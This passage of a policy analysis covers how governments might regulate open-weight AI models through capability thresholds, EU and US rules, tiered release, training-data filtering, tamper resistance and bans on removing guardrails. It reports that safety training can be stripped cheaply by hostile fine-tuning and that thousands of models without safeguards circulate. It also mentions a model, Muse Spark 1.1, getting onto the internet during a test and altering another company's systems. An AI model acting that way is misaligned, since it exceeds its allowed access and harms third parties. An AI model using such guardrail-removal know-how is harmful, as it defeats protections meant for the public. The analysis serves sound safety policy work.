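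For biology, the team trained gpt-oss to use a web browser and gave it specialist questions and laboratory protocols. Early experiments had shown that it was weakest at debugging protocols, so they had another model, o3, plant errors in real protocols for gpt-oss to find. For hacking, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

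The altered model did much better in biology, partly because it no longer refused. It scored one point above o3 on the test of practical knowledge, but below o3 on OpenAI's other biology tests and below human experts at debugging protocols. The nonprofit SecureBio ran four more tests, on which the altered model scored about the same as o3 and three to five points above DeepSeek's R1-0528 with browsing.

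Training for hacking raised scores on professional-level challenges only slightly, and the increase was within the margin of error. In simulated networks, every model failed every task unless the researchers gave it hints. Most failures came from poor time management, clumsy use of tools and stopping too early, which more training on hacking did not fix. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. That many attempts might be feasible for an attacker searching public code for flaws, but not for one trying to stay unnoticed on a live network.

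According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI regarded o3 as below High in both fields, and its safety advisory group reached the same conclusion about the altered gpt-oss. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of the released version of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the other open models, so the comparison probably overstates what gpt-oss added.

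The study was a large improvement on counting refusals, but it could still have underestimated the worst case. The researchers note that they used small training sets and simple tools, and that an attacker could put back biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the training data. A bigger problem is that the study measured what attackers could do with the methods of August 2025, and gpt-oss will stay available while those methods improve. A threshold for open models therefore needs a safety margin. Regulators could estimate its size by retesting older open models each year with the latest tools and seeing how far their scores rise.

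Tse and colleagues go further than OpenAI's study. They consider testing under hostile fine-tuning necessary before any frontier open release, and they list other attacks that change the weights without much training, such as editing them directly, compressing the model or merging it with another. They recommend repeating the relevant tests whenever the developer changes the training data, the model's tools or the release plan.

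### Where to draw the line

Regulators can set the line at a fixed level of ability, or compare each model with the open or closed models that already exist.

OpenAI's High threshold is fixed, and in July 2025 the company treated a closed model, ChatGPT Agent, as having reached it in biology. AISI has variously estimated that open models are four to ten months behind closed ones in hacking. If the lag in biology was similar, open models reached the same level between November 2025 and May 2026, and a law using that threshold would now restrict the leading ones. Those restrictions would be right if models that reach the threshold are dangerous, but a serious mistake if they have only scored well on a written test.

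The second kind of threshold is based on marginal risk and restricts a model only if it is clearly more dangerous than the open models already available. A US export rule from January 2025 tied its threshold to the strongest open model. Such a threshold rises automatically as open models improve, but it may never restrict any model. Wallace and colleagues gave marginal risk more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases, but they advised developers to consider absolute risk too, since small increases in risk can add up.

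Tse and colleagues propose deciding how thoroughly to test a model by comparing it with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them would get the most intensive testing and an outside audit, one that equals them would get standard tests, and one well below them would get a simplified evaluation. This saves small developers money, but it is risky when closed models improve quickly, because a model half a year behind may do everything that worried people about the best model half a year ago. GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on hacking, which a regulator might reasonably call well below the frontier, but it could still build working attacks on Firefox.

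For the final decision, the same framework asks developers to consider the model's abilities together with who might misuse it, where people might run it and how well society could cope with the harm. A country with good cyber defences could accept a more capable model. But people in any country can use published weights, so the least prepared country bears the risk, however well the developer's home country could cope. Tse and colleagues want developers to make an overall judgement on these points rather than apply a separate test for each. This is sensible advice for a developer, but an inspector would struggle to show that a developer had judged wrongly.

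### Who runs the tests

OpenAI tested gpt-oss itself, then asked outsiders to review its methods. One reviewer, the nonprofit evaluator METR (2025), made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI said it had adopted nine. METR considered six of the 17 urgent and judged that OpenAI had carried out five of those, including fixing a biology test that had overstated the model's performance.

The sixth recommendation was to publish clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI answered that it decided through "a holistic process", and later that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, which it did not share. Outsiders can therefore see gpt-oss's scores but can't tell how close it came to being rated High.

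The terms of the review were also narrow. METR could recommend only steps OpenAI could complete in 14 business days, worked under a nondisclosure agreement and did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model. The threat model excluded attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, as well as the case of a legitimate biology company heavily retraining gpt-oss and publishing the result for others to build on. The second case matters because, as Tse and colleagues explain, unskilled users can download a version of a model that a more capable team has already altered.

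A tester appointed by law would need the weights before the developer publishes them, since an evaluator with access only through the developer's service cannot test every way of altering the model. The tester would also need staff who can fine-tune a model as well as a leading laboratory. Few developers could match OpenAI's test, and a law that made every developer pay for such a test would favour large companies. A public institute could do the work for small developers and charge large ones.

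*Beyond the Binary* would give the main role to national AI safety institutes, working with intelligence and biosecurity agencies that have information they cannot publish. The institutes would turn sensitive findings into guidance for regulators and for coordination between countries. It also recommends that institutes in different countries agree on thresholds. Otherwise, one developer can withhold a model as too dangerous while another publishes a similar one. Anthropic warned in 2025 that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might help with weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek published an R1 update that scored higher on general benchmarks. *Beyond the Binary* acknowledges that those benchmarks do not measure the abilities that worried Anthropic, so the comparison is a reason to test R1 but does not show that it was equally dangerous.

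The pass mark should be public before testing starts, whoever runs the tests. The agency can keep the questions secret, because publishing them would help developers train for the test and might help attackers.

### What the EU requires above its line

A developer whose model exceeds the threshold might have to notify the government, run tests, delay the release or cancel it. The EU's rules mainly require notification and testing.

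The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them for regulators, inform businesses that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. It exempts developers from the first two duties if they publish the weights and information about the model's design and use under a free and open-source licence. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a licence that makes some users obtain separate commercial terms does not qualify, so K3's licence, which sets special conditions for large hosts, probably falls outside the exemption.

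The exemption does not apply above 10^25 FLOP, where the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models. According to Pinsent Masons, developers must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of passing the threshold or becoming aware that they have, though they can argue that their model is an exception. They then have to test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

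None of these duties forbids open release. The Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but a recall would not retrieve copies of weights already published. The time to intervene is therefore between notice and publication. Because the two-week notice period is counted from the training run, not from the release, the AI Office should normally learn about a model while the developer still has the only copy.

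The guidelines also give a developer's duties to any company that modifies a model, if the modification uses more than a third as much computation as the original training. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, far more than a law firm would need to adapt the model to its contracts. The rule spares ordinary fine-tuners, as intended, but it does not protect against malicious ones. Suppose an attacker rents chips for $2 an hour each, and each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A million dollars buys about 7 × 10^23 operations, roughly 2% of Llama's original training. Removing refusals costs far less, since a small number of harmful examples can undo safety training, according to Tse and colleagues.

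As open models improve, the EU's line will miss efficient models like K2 and catch growing numbers of large but ordinary ones. The Act partly remedies this by letting the Commission change the line, or designate a model below it as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users. But designation takes time, and a developer can publish the weights before officials decide. The Commission could shorten the process by naming in advance a test score that would lead it to designate a model.

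### The US framework and the bills in Congress

The US framework of August 2026 has no published threshold because the White House does not plan to release the text. According to Axios, companies can voluntarily submit closed models for government review under agreed security terms. Companies take part to stay in the government's "good graces", a source said, which gives Chinese developers little reason to join. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen".

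That explains why the framework does not cover Chinese developers but not why it leaves out American open models. In Tech Policy Press, Mark MacCarthy of Georgetown University uses Meta's Muse Spark as an example. Version 1.1, a closed model, got onto the internet during a security test because of a misconfiguration and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no sense in exempting it from review for that reason. The exemption also gives companies an incentive to publish the weights of models they expect to fail a review.

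Reviewers can remove an open model's guardrails before the review and base their decision on what the model can do without them. OpenAI's study suggests this approach, which answers the usual objection that review is pointless because attackers will remove the guardrails. It is a better answer than MacCarthy's, which is that people can also strip safety features from closed models by fine-tuning or distilling them. That reply understates the difference between open and closed models, because a closed developer can stop offering fine-tuning and close suspicious accounts.

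MacCarthy also argues that a mandatory review would need the power to ban models that fail. Three proposals in Congress, none of them law, would let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) in the publication Transformer. Each would also set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and establish evaluations. The proposals would affect open weights differently because they act at different times.

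Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. A refusal can keep open weights out of circulation only before they are released, so the bill would suit open models best if it defines release to include uploading weights. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so an open developer could not be sure in advance what it had to satisfy. A power to block a model would also have little effect if the regulator used it after publication.

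The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to see models before release. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Open developers can't limit that liability by monitoring how people use the model, as closed developers can, so the bill should specify whether developers are liable for copies that others fine-tune. If they are, the liability alone could stop open release. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months. If open models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, they will probably have passed today's best closed models by then.

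### Release in tiers

Several proposals replace a single threshold with tiers. Cheung and Wang describe two from Chinese scholars. Chen Bing of Nankai University presented his at a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May 2026, and Huang Li published hers in a journal the same year. Neither proposal is law, though China's draft export catalogue takes a similar approach.

| Proposal | Open release | Release with conditions | No open release |
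|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond the Binary* | Most models | Verified researchers or sandboxes, for frontier models above safety thresholds | Possibly some future models |
| Chen Bing | Basic and general-purpose technology, after filing with the regulator | Strategic and frontier technology, after a security assessment and under export controls | Core national security technology, with limited exceptions |
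| Huang Li | Models not on the negative list | None described | Models that could help make biological or chemical weapons, or find system vulnerabilities |
| Tse and colleagues | Green zone | Yellow zone: staged, gated or hosted access | Red zone: release suspended |

*Beyond the Binary* says developers should have to show credible evidence that a model's risks can be reduced before they open it. For models over the threshold, it recommends either letting credentialed researchers download them, as the UK Biobank does with medical data, or letting researchers use them in a sandbox without copying the weights. The sandbox is safer, since one leaked download would make the model public. But it is a form of closed access, and researchers who need to change the weights freely would lose much of the benefit of an open model.

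Putting the burden of proof on developers could also amount to a ban on the most capable open-weight models. If attackers can always remove guardrails, a developer can't rely on them to prove that a model is safe. It would have to prove either that the model lacks dangerous abilities or that society can cope with them. *Beyond the Binary* accepts that some models may eventually be too dangerous for any open tier.

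Chen's middle tier depends on the word "frontier". A model that counts as frontier today will be ordinary in a year or two, so without a way to move models down, the tier would gradually fill with models that no longer need a security assessment. China's draft catalogue avoids this problem because one of its tests is whether a model ranks among the world's ten most capable. The models in the top ten change as better ones appear, but the test always covers ten models, even if the eleventh is also dangerous.

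Huang's list, the strictest, would bar publication of any model whose weights someone could use to find system vulnerabilities. Most good coding models can find some flaws, so read literally, this would ban the open release of nearly all of them, and of more each year. A workable version would specify the kind of target and the amount of human help, such as breaking into an up-to-date browser without expert guidance. Her entry on biological and chemical weapons is worded just as loosely, but a fixed line has a better case there because people cannot patch a disease as they can a browser.

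An engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing the weights of China's best models changes little, since most people lack the hardware to run them at a dangerous scale. This is reasonable for private copies of a model like K3, but it doesn't account for attackers who rent the model from a careless host, and the argument will weaken as smaller models gain the same abilities.

Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3, an example Tse and colleagues use, shows what the yellow zone can achieve. It gives security partners a two-week head start, which is enough for two rounds of weekly browser updates, but many hospitals and factories take longer to install fixes. Staged release only delays publication unless a bad test result can stop the last stage. A regulator should base the delay on what defenders need to do and state which test result would cancel publication.

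### When a foreign model crosses the line first

A capability threshold binds only developers that the government setting it can regulate. If Congress had set one above Amazon's Ergo but below China's stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro, Amazon could have published Ergo but not a successor as good as K3.1 Pro, even though Americans could already download K3.1 Pro.

The government could respond by making repositories and hosts remove the foreign model as well. MacCarthy favours this and would require every model, foreign or domestic, to pass US safety checks before it enters the US market. He hopes this would also give the government leverage to negotiate common limits with China. Without such an agreement, people outside the United States and Americans with private copies would continue to use the model.

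Alternatively, the law could lift the restriction once an equally capable open model is available. Domestic developers could then still publish, but later, and the restriction would last only while it kept an ability out of circulation. However, the most permissive country would set the threshold for everyone. A government could reduce this problem by requiring its own testers to confirm that the foreign model is as capable, since developers' benchmark scores often overstate what open models can do.

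The comparison should include the hardware a model needs. Wallace and colleagues note that test scores don't reflect differences in how easily people can run or fine-tune a model. If a developer produced a model as capable as K3.1 Pro that ran on a laptop, its scores would show no increase in capability, but attackers would no longer need to rent servers from a company that might notice them. The restriction on that model should stay in place even though a larger one with the same abilities is already public.

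## Keeping guardrails in place

A guardrail requirement lets a developer publish a dangerous model that a capability threshold would block, provided that something in the model keeps it from helping with harmful requests. The law can require developers to make these guardrails durable, or forbid everyone else to remove them. Current guardrails can be removed at little cost, so training a model to refuse would not satisfy the developer's duty. A ban on removal would have to cover work that people can do unseen at home.

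For now, developers decide for themselves how durable a guardrail must be. OpenAI tested gpt-oss by attacking it before release. DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable tests, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* California's legislature tried to set a legal duty in 2024 with SB 1047, which would have barred developers of the largest models from releasing one if there was an unreasonable risk that the model, or a derivative of it, would cause or help cause a catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have left developers and courts to decide which risks were unreasonable, at a time when research on durable guardrails was at an early stage.

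### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A model that refuses to answer may still contain the answer, but if it never learned the material, an attacker would have to teach it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on biology by measuring knowledge of subjects close to biological weapons but fairly harmless in themselves.

Their filter had two stages. Software first searched each training document for terms on a list, such as "pathogen". About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed without further checks. A small AI model then read the rest and estimated how likely each was to contain the unwanted knowledge. A news story about contaminated salad might fail the first check and pass the second. The filter used less than 1% as much computation as the training. The strictest version skipped the second stage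 and removed every document the word list caught, which was more than 8% of them.

The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered. The filtered models did about as well as the others on unrelated tests. The researchers then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on scientific papers about the missing subjects. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps (rounds of adjusting the weights) and about 300 million tokens of this training, over ten times as much as models protected only after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the missing knowledge either, so a law firm that adapts such a model to its contracts would be unlikely to make it dangerous by accident.

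Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that an attack of ten thousand steps takes about ten hours on a single chip, or roughly $50 at $5 an hour. This assumes the attacker already has suitable text and knows how to fine-tune a model. O'Brien and colleagues expect getting the text to be the harder part. The research material they used had cost its makers more than $200,000, and dangerous material should be harder to collect. Filtering is therefore a better defence against an amateur than against a state laboratory, which has its own experts and documents.

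Filtering training data collects the dangerous documents in one place. O'Brien and colleagues published their models and code but withheld the documents they had removed. A rule that requires filtering should also require developers to secure or delete the removed documents, because they are what an attacker would need.

Filtering whole documents also discards harmless text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve biology, the most closely related subject. After this filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. When whole documents were removed, the equivalent figure was about one-thirtieth. The model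 trained on word-filtered text scored near chance on two medical exams, but did only slightly worse in biology and not noticeably worse in other subjects.

Rathi and Radford also found that a model can learn to refuse questions on a subject it knows little about. Their best word-filtered model refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, but refused ordinary questions no more often. The model trained with whole documents removed had trouble telling medical questions from ordinary ones. Developers can therefore combine filtering with refusals, but a regulator should check that the combination works.

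The results are less encouraging for specialised biology models. Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids much as a chatbot learns from text, and developers usually publish their weights. Maiwald and colleagues trained such models in five sizes, up to 3 billion weights, leaving viral proteins out of the training data. This filtering made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins and had little effect on other tasks. But fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost ability for no more than about $80, even with the largest model. Two well-known biology models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, have relied on this kind of filtering.

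### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers can also try to make a model hard to alter. In one method, called circuit breaking, the developer retrains a finished model so that dangerous text scrambles its internal signals, while its signals for harmless text stay the same. In another, the developer disturbs the internal signals to provoke a harmful answer and trains the model to behave well anyway. In a third, the developer simulates an attacker by repeatedly fine-tuning the model for harm during training, and adjusts it so that later attacks work less well.

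Guardrails added after the main training run have not withstood tampering for long. In a 2025 talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper said that the best of them usually withstand a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning, or perhaps a couple of hundred. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and Tseng, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, including some with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering, trying many settings for each attack on each model. The defences largely failed. A defence can look strong because the tester chose poor attack settings, so a regulator should not accept a result from a single attempt.

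Resistance lasts longer when the developer builds it in from the start. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, removed medical documents from the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one step that made the model worse at predicting the most medical of those documents. For models with about a billion weights, an attacker needed 100,000 tokens of medical text to match an unfiltered model when the developer had only filtered the data. With the extra training, the attacker needed 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many.

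That attack is still tiny, at about 0.01% of the model's original training. But the method's advantage over filtering alone grew with model size, from three times at 113 million weights to 20 times at a billion. The method did little damage to the models' general ability but more to their ability in biology.

| Test | Largest model | Missing subject | Hostile fine-tuning | Effect on other abilities |
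|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion weights | Biology close to weapons | Resisted up to about 300 million tokens | None seen |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Medicine | Needed 13 times as many tokens as after a leading unlearning method | Slight loss in biology |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Viral proteins | Undone for about $80 or less | Almost none |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | Medicine | Undone with 2.09 million tokens | Some loss in biology |

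Filtering alone held out for up to 300 million tokens in one of these studies and for 100,000 in another. The studies used different models, subjects and tests, so the figures don't mean that one filter was 3,000 times better. But the gap shows that a law requiring "tamper-resistant" models would mean very little unless it specified the attack and what counts as success.

These results also don't show what would happen in a model the size of Kimi K3, which has about 400 times as many weights as the largest model in the table. Rathi and Radford found that bigger models needed a smaller amount of hostile fine-tuning relative to their original training. Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite on one of their measures. A regulator would have to test a large model directly.

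### When someone supplies the missing knowledge

A model that never learned a subject can still answer questions about it when given the relevant text. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and paired each with a scientific abstract containing the answer. The filtered models did well. Circuit breaking made models much worse at using the abstracts, but no defence withstood the combination of abstracts and hostile fine-tuning.

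This matters because many models can now search the web. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right document can also read it without a model's help, which limits what the model adds. But a capable model might find and combine hundreds of papers that an amateur wouldn't understand. It might also search badly, since experts find answers in their own field more easily than beginners do. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models. Until someone runs one, a regulator should test a filtered model with a search tool and relevant documents, because an attacker would provide both.

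### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Filtering seems to work best on whole fields of science and less well on narrower topics or general tendencies such as toxic language, according to Casper and colleagues. They regard it as an open question whether filtering would work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need many of the same skills. A programmer who can find and fix a flaw in a browser already knows much of what is needed to exploit one.

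When Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data so that the open release would not extend what freely available models can do. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of Moonshot's in-house test, in which models had to exploit real software flaws.

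| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

The released model failed 19% of the tasks, twice as many as the version trained without the cuts. But its score still rose by 47.7 points over K3's, 83% of the 57.2 points it would have gained without the cuts. K3.1 Pro was also much better than K3 at general programming, which probably accounts for a large part of the improvement in hacking.

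Moonshot achieved its aim by its own measure, because DeepSeek's open model scored higher, but outside testing was less reassuring. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, reports that the model matched Anthropic's restricted model on three simulated networks with stronger defences than AISI had used before. AISI called it the first open-weight model to reach that level. Neither model completed the hardest network. Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026) puts the cost of each successful attack at about $42.

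K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, so AISI did not need to alter the model or trick it into helping. If Moonshot trained the model to refuse hacking requests, that training had no effect in these tests. A law against removing guardrails would not have affected an attacker who used the model as AISI did.

A regulator could conclude from this case that filtering is practical in a leading commercial model and reduces hacking ability somewhat, but not that a filtered model is safe. The published comparison covers the model only as released, so it does not show how long the reduction would last under hostile fine-tuning. An attacker might recover the missing 9.5 points quickly.

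Moonshot helped regulators most by testing a version without the cuts. If it had published only the 81%, outsiders would have seen a large jump from K3 without knowing whether the filter had any effect. A regulator should ask for this comparison, along with both versions' scores on ordinary programming, to see how much the cuts worsen the model for legitimate users. It should also use tests that the developer did not write. ExploitBench, a separate test on which CAISI scored K3 at 32%, would be a good starting point.

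### Four ways to forbid removal

The duty on other people can apply when they remove a guardrail, share the altered model, run it for customers or use it to cause harm. No major jurisdiction appears to have a general ban on removing refusals from a model, but laws on similar subjects exist.

| What the law forbids | Who can break it unnoticed | Closest existing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a guardrail | Anyone with a private copy | China's ban on removing AI labels |
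| Sharing an altered model | People who trade files privately | UK offence covering tools for child abuse imagery |
| Running an altered model for customers | Small services, especially abroad | Consumer and privacy law against "nudify" sites |
| Harmful use | People whose crimes nobody discovers | Ordinary criminal law |

Since September 2025, Chinese rules have prohibited maliciously deleting or hiding the labels that mark content as AI-generated, or supplying tools to do so. California's AI Transparency Act makes large providers require their licensees, by contract, to keep a system's ability to add similar labels to its output. A provider that learns a licensee has disabled this ability must revoke the licence within 96 hours. A licensee of an open-weight model would then lose the legal right to use it but would still have the file.

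A ban on removing refusals would need to be limited to malicious removal, because fine-tuning can weaken a guardrail unintentionally. Police would still have no way of noticing what someone does on their own computer. The ban might add to the sentence of someone caught for another offence, but it would rarely help police catch anyone.

Modified models are visible once people upload them. Casper found about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people had fine-tuned to have no safeguards, many of them advertised as such. A ban on sharing these models would make them harder for beginners to find, though skilled attackers could still make their own.

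The UK government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, set out an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an image generator made or adapted to produce child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence covers a derivative that someone has trained for the purpose, but not a general image model that a criminal might misuse. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime similarly calls for its members to outlaw the supply of programs designed or adapted primarily for computer crime, if the supplier intends them for that use.

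A purpose test works well for tools built to make abuse imagery, because they have no legitimate public use. But it works badly for a language model that answers every question, because the uploader can truthfully say that it also writes poems and debugs code. A drafter could instead use an ability test, forbidding anyone to publish a version of a listed model that gives substantial help with named harms, whatever the uploader's purpose. The regulator would list only models capable enough to add risk. Most of the 7,000 are probably too weak for that, and checking them all would waste the regulator's time.

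**Repositories and hosts.** Repositories already enforce their own rules. Hugging Face's content policy bars sexual content that involves children or was made without the consent of the people shown. In 2022 it blocked access to GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from a notoriously offensive message board. But it has left online thousands of models that do not refuse requests. GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, bars projects designed for making sexual images of people without their consent, another rule that depends on a project's purpose.

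When one repository bans a model, users can move it to another. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models made to imitate real people. In July the news site 404 Media reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. A law can at least bind every repository in its territory. From January 2027, California will forbid repositories from knowingly offering generative AI systems that lack the markings its law requires. Limiting the ban to knowing violations is sensible, because a repository can act on complaints but could not test every upload for every harm.

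Companies that run altered models for customers are easier to find because they need to advertise and take payments. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney used existing laws to sue the operators of 16 websites that turned ordinary photographs into nude images. A ban on hosting any altered model would be too broad, because an altered model behind a good filter may refuse more harmful requests than the original does without one. The rule should therefore require a test of the service customers receive and let the host decide how to pass it.

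The law can target harmful use alone. In May 2024 US prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man with using the image model Stable Diffusion to make obscene pictures of children. Existing law covered the pictures, so prosecutors did not need a law about AI models. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

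Punishing only harmful use leaves researchers and hobbyists alone, but the punishment comes after the harm. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse imagery, has observed that offenders prefer open models because they can run them offline, where nobody moderates what they make. That is a good reason to create a separate offence covering the tools, so that police can act when they find a model, even if they have not yet found a victim.

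### Who needs a model that doesn't refuse

Security teams need a model that does not refuse their requests when they handle real attacks, as Hugging Face did after an intrusion into its systems. Testers need one too, as OpenAI did for its worst-case test of gpt-oss. Researchers also compare altered models with the originals to learn why some protections last longer than others.

Some people remove restrictions that have nothing to do with safety. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions censored in China. A law against removing "guardrails" could make such retraining illegal if the original developer decided what counted as a guardrail. The law should list the harms it covers, such as biological weapons and child abuse imagery, and let people remove restrictions unrelated to them.

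A drafter could exempt certain people, such as licensed security companies and university researchers. Eligibility would be easy to check, but the exemption would exclude independent researchers, and a hospital under cyberattack at the weekend couldn't wait for a permit. The drafter could instead exempt certain purposes, as the Budapest Convention does for authorised testing and the protection of computer systems. This would cover more people, but an attacker could falsely claim to be doing research.

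In November 2025 the UK government proposed changing its bill so that approved AI developers and child-protection groups could test whether models can produce abuse imagery. Without that approval, a tester who got a model to produce such an image would be committing a crime. Approval in advance makes sense here because few organisations need to do this work and they rarely have to do it at short notice.

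A simpler rule for hacking and biology would leave private alteration legal for everyone and restrict only the publication of altered versions of listed models. The hospital could then prepare its own model without asking anyone. Researchers could share an altered model by giving colleagues remote access or sending copies to a few verified institutions. Attackers could also alter models in private, but a ban on removing guardrails would not have stopped them.

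Filtering offers another way to serve legitimate users. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company running a closed model could keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights and put it in a separate database for trusted customers. The developer of an open model could similarly publish the filtered weights and let verified biologists consult the database through a service. An attacker could still supply the model with other documents, but would not get the developer's collection.

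### A standard for a durable guardrail

A workable standard has to specify the harmful ability, the attack that the guardrail must withstand and the result that counts as failure. One way to do this is to measure how much of the ability that the guardrail was meant to remove remains after an attack:

R = (A − F) / (U − F)

U is the score of the same model without the guardrail. A is the best score testers can get from the guarded model within a fixed budget. F, the floor, is a score the regulator accepts as adding no new danger, such as that of the best open model available on a fixed date. If R is 0 or less, the attacked model scores no higher than the floor. If R is 1, the guardrail has had no effect. A regulator might require R to be no higher than 0.2.

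The budget could be $10,000 of computing, plus relevant training text and a search tool, to represent a determined individual or small group rather than a state. Independent testers should try several kinds of attack with many settings, and repeat the work each year as methods improve. The guarded model should stay within a point or two of the other version on unrelated tests, so that a developer can't pass by making the model useless.

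Most of the figures for a trial are available for Kimi K3.1 Pro. U is 90.5 in Moonshot's in-house test, and A is at least 81 before any attack. If the regulator uses K3's score of 33.3 as the floor, R is at least 47.7 divided by 57.2, or 0.83. The model therefore fails before the testers spend any of their $10,000.

With DeepSeek V4.1-Flash as the floor, F is 85.7, and K3.1 Pro passes as released because its score is lower. But it would exceed the limit of 0.2 if fine-tuning raised its score by only 5.7 points, so nobody can say whether it meets the standard until someone runs the fine-tuning attack. AISI found that K3.1 Pro was the first open model to match Mythos 5, which also suggests that a floor based on one test can be misleading. A regulator should calculate R separately for short exploitation tasks and for long attacks on networks, and use the worse result.

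Measuring U is expensive when the guardrail is a filter, because the developer has to train a second model. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, so the second model may have needed only that extra training. A developer that filters from the start could train pairs of small models and use them to estimate the effect on the large one. The estimate would be uncertain, because Rathi and Radford found that filtering had a stronger effect on larger models.

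Few if any current methods would pass a test that gave the attacker a budget of $10,000. In the biology studies, the computing needed to undo the filters cost less than $100, provided the attacker had the right text. A law that required a pass for open release would in effect ban the open release of any model that would be dangerous without its guardrail. A lower test budget would let more models through, but the certificate would then mean only that the guardrail stops people unwilling to spend $100.

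A regulator can still require developers to filter biology from the training data, report how much they removed and publish R. Filtering takes less than 1% of the computation, makes an amateur's task harder and survives fine-tuning by users who aren't trying to undo it. The decision on whether to allow release should depend on A, the model's ability after the attack, because that is the figure to compare with a capability threshold.

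## Checking that the control is lawful and enforceable

After choosing a control, a drafter has to check whether the government has the legal power to impose it, then whether anyone could tell if people were obeying it. In the United States, the legal check starts with export law, which the Commerce Department used against two closed models in June 2026.

### Published technology in export law

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of technology and software. Cremean (2026) explains that such controls exist because adversaries can use American AI to strengthen their armies and economies.

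Commerce's export regulations exclude anything "published", meaning available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Posting a file on a website open to everyone normally counts as publishing it. A model that anyone can download from Hugging Face and share is therefore generally outside export law, even when someone in China downloads it. The EU's export regulation has a similar exclusion for technology and software in the public domain.

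This exclusion can penalise developers who release models cautiously. Suppose an American developer gives its weights to twenty verified security companies abroad for two weeks before publishing them. During those two weeks the weights are not public, so the developer may need export licences for the twenty companies. If it skips the trial and publishes at once, it may need none. A government that wants developers to release models in stages should create a licence exception for such trials.

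Whether export controls cover the first upload of a model's weights is open to dispute. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the Commerce Department's export bureau (BIS) has long treated making software available for download abroad as an export. Commerce could argue that the weights are still unpublished when the upload begins, and the developer could answer that the upload itself publishes them. A drafter who wants power over first release should write it into the rule instead of leaving a court to choose between these readings.

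The exclusion is in Commerce's regulations, so the department could narrow it without a new statute, as it has done for guns. Since 2020 it has kept control of files posted online that a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine can use directly to make a firearm's frame or receiver. Weights resemble those files because a machine runs them and hardly anyone reads them.

In 2000 the Commerce Department chose a lighter control for encryption, allowing people to publish source code if they sent the government a copy or the web address. A similar duty to give notice of new weights would take developers little effort. If developers had to give notice a few weeks before publication, officials would also have time to test the model, though they would need some other power to stop its release.

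### The January 2025 rule on closed weights

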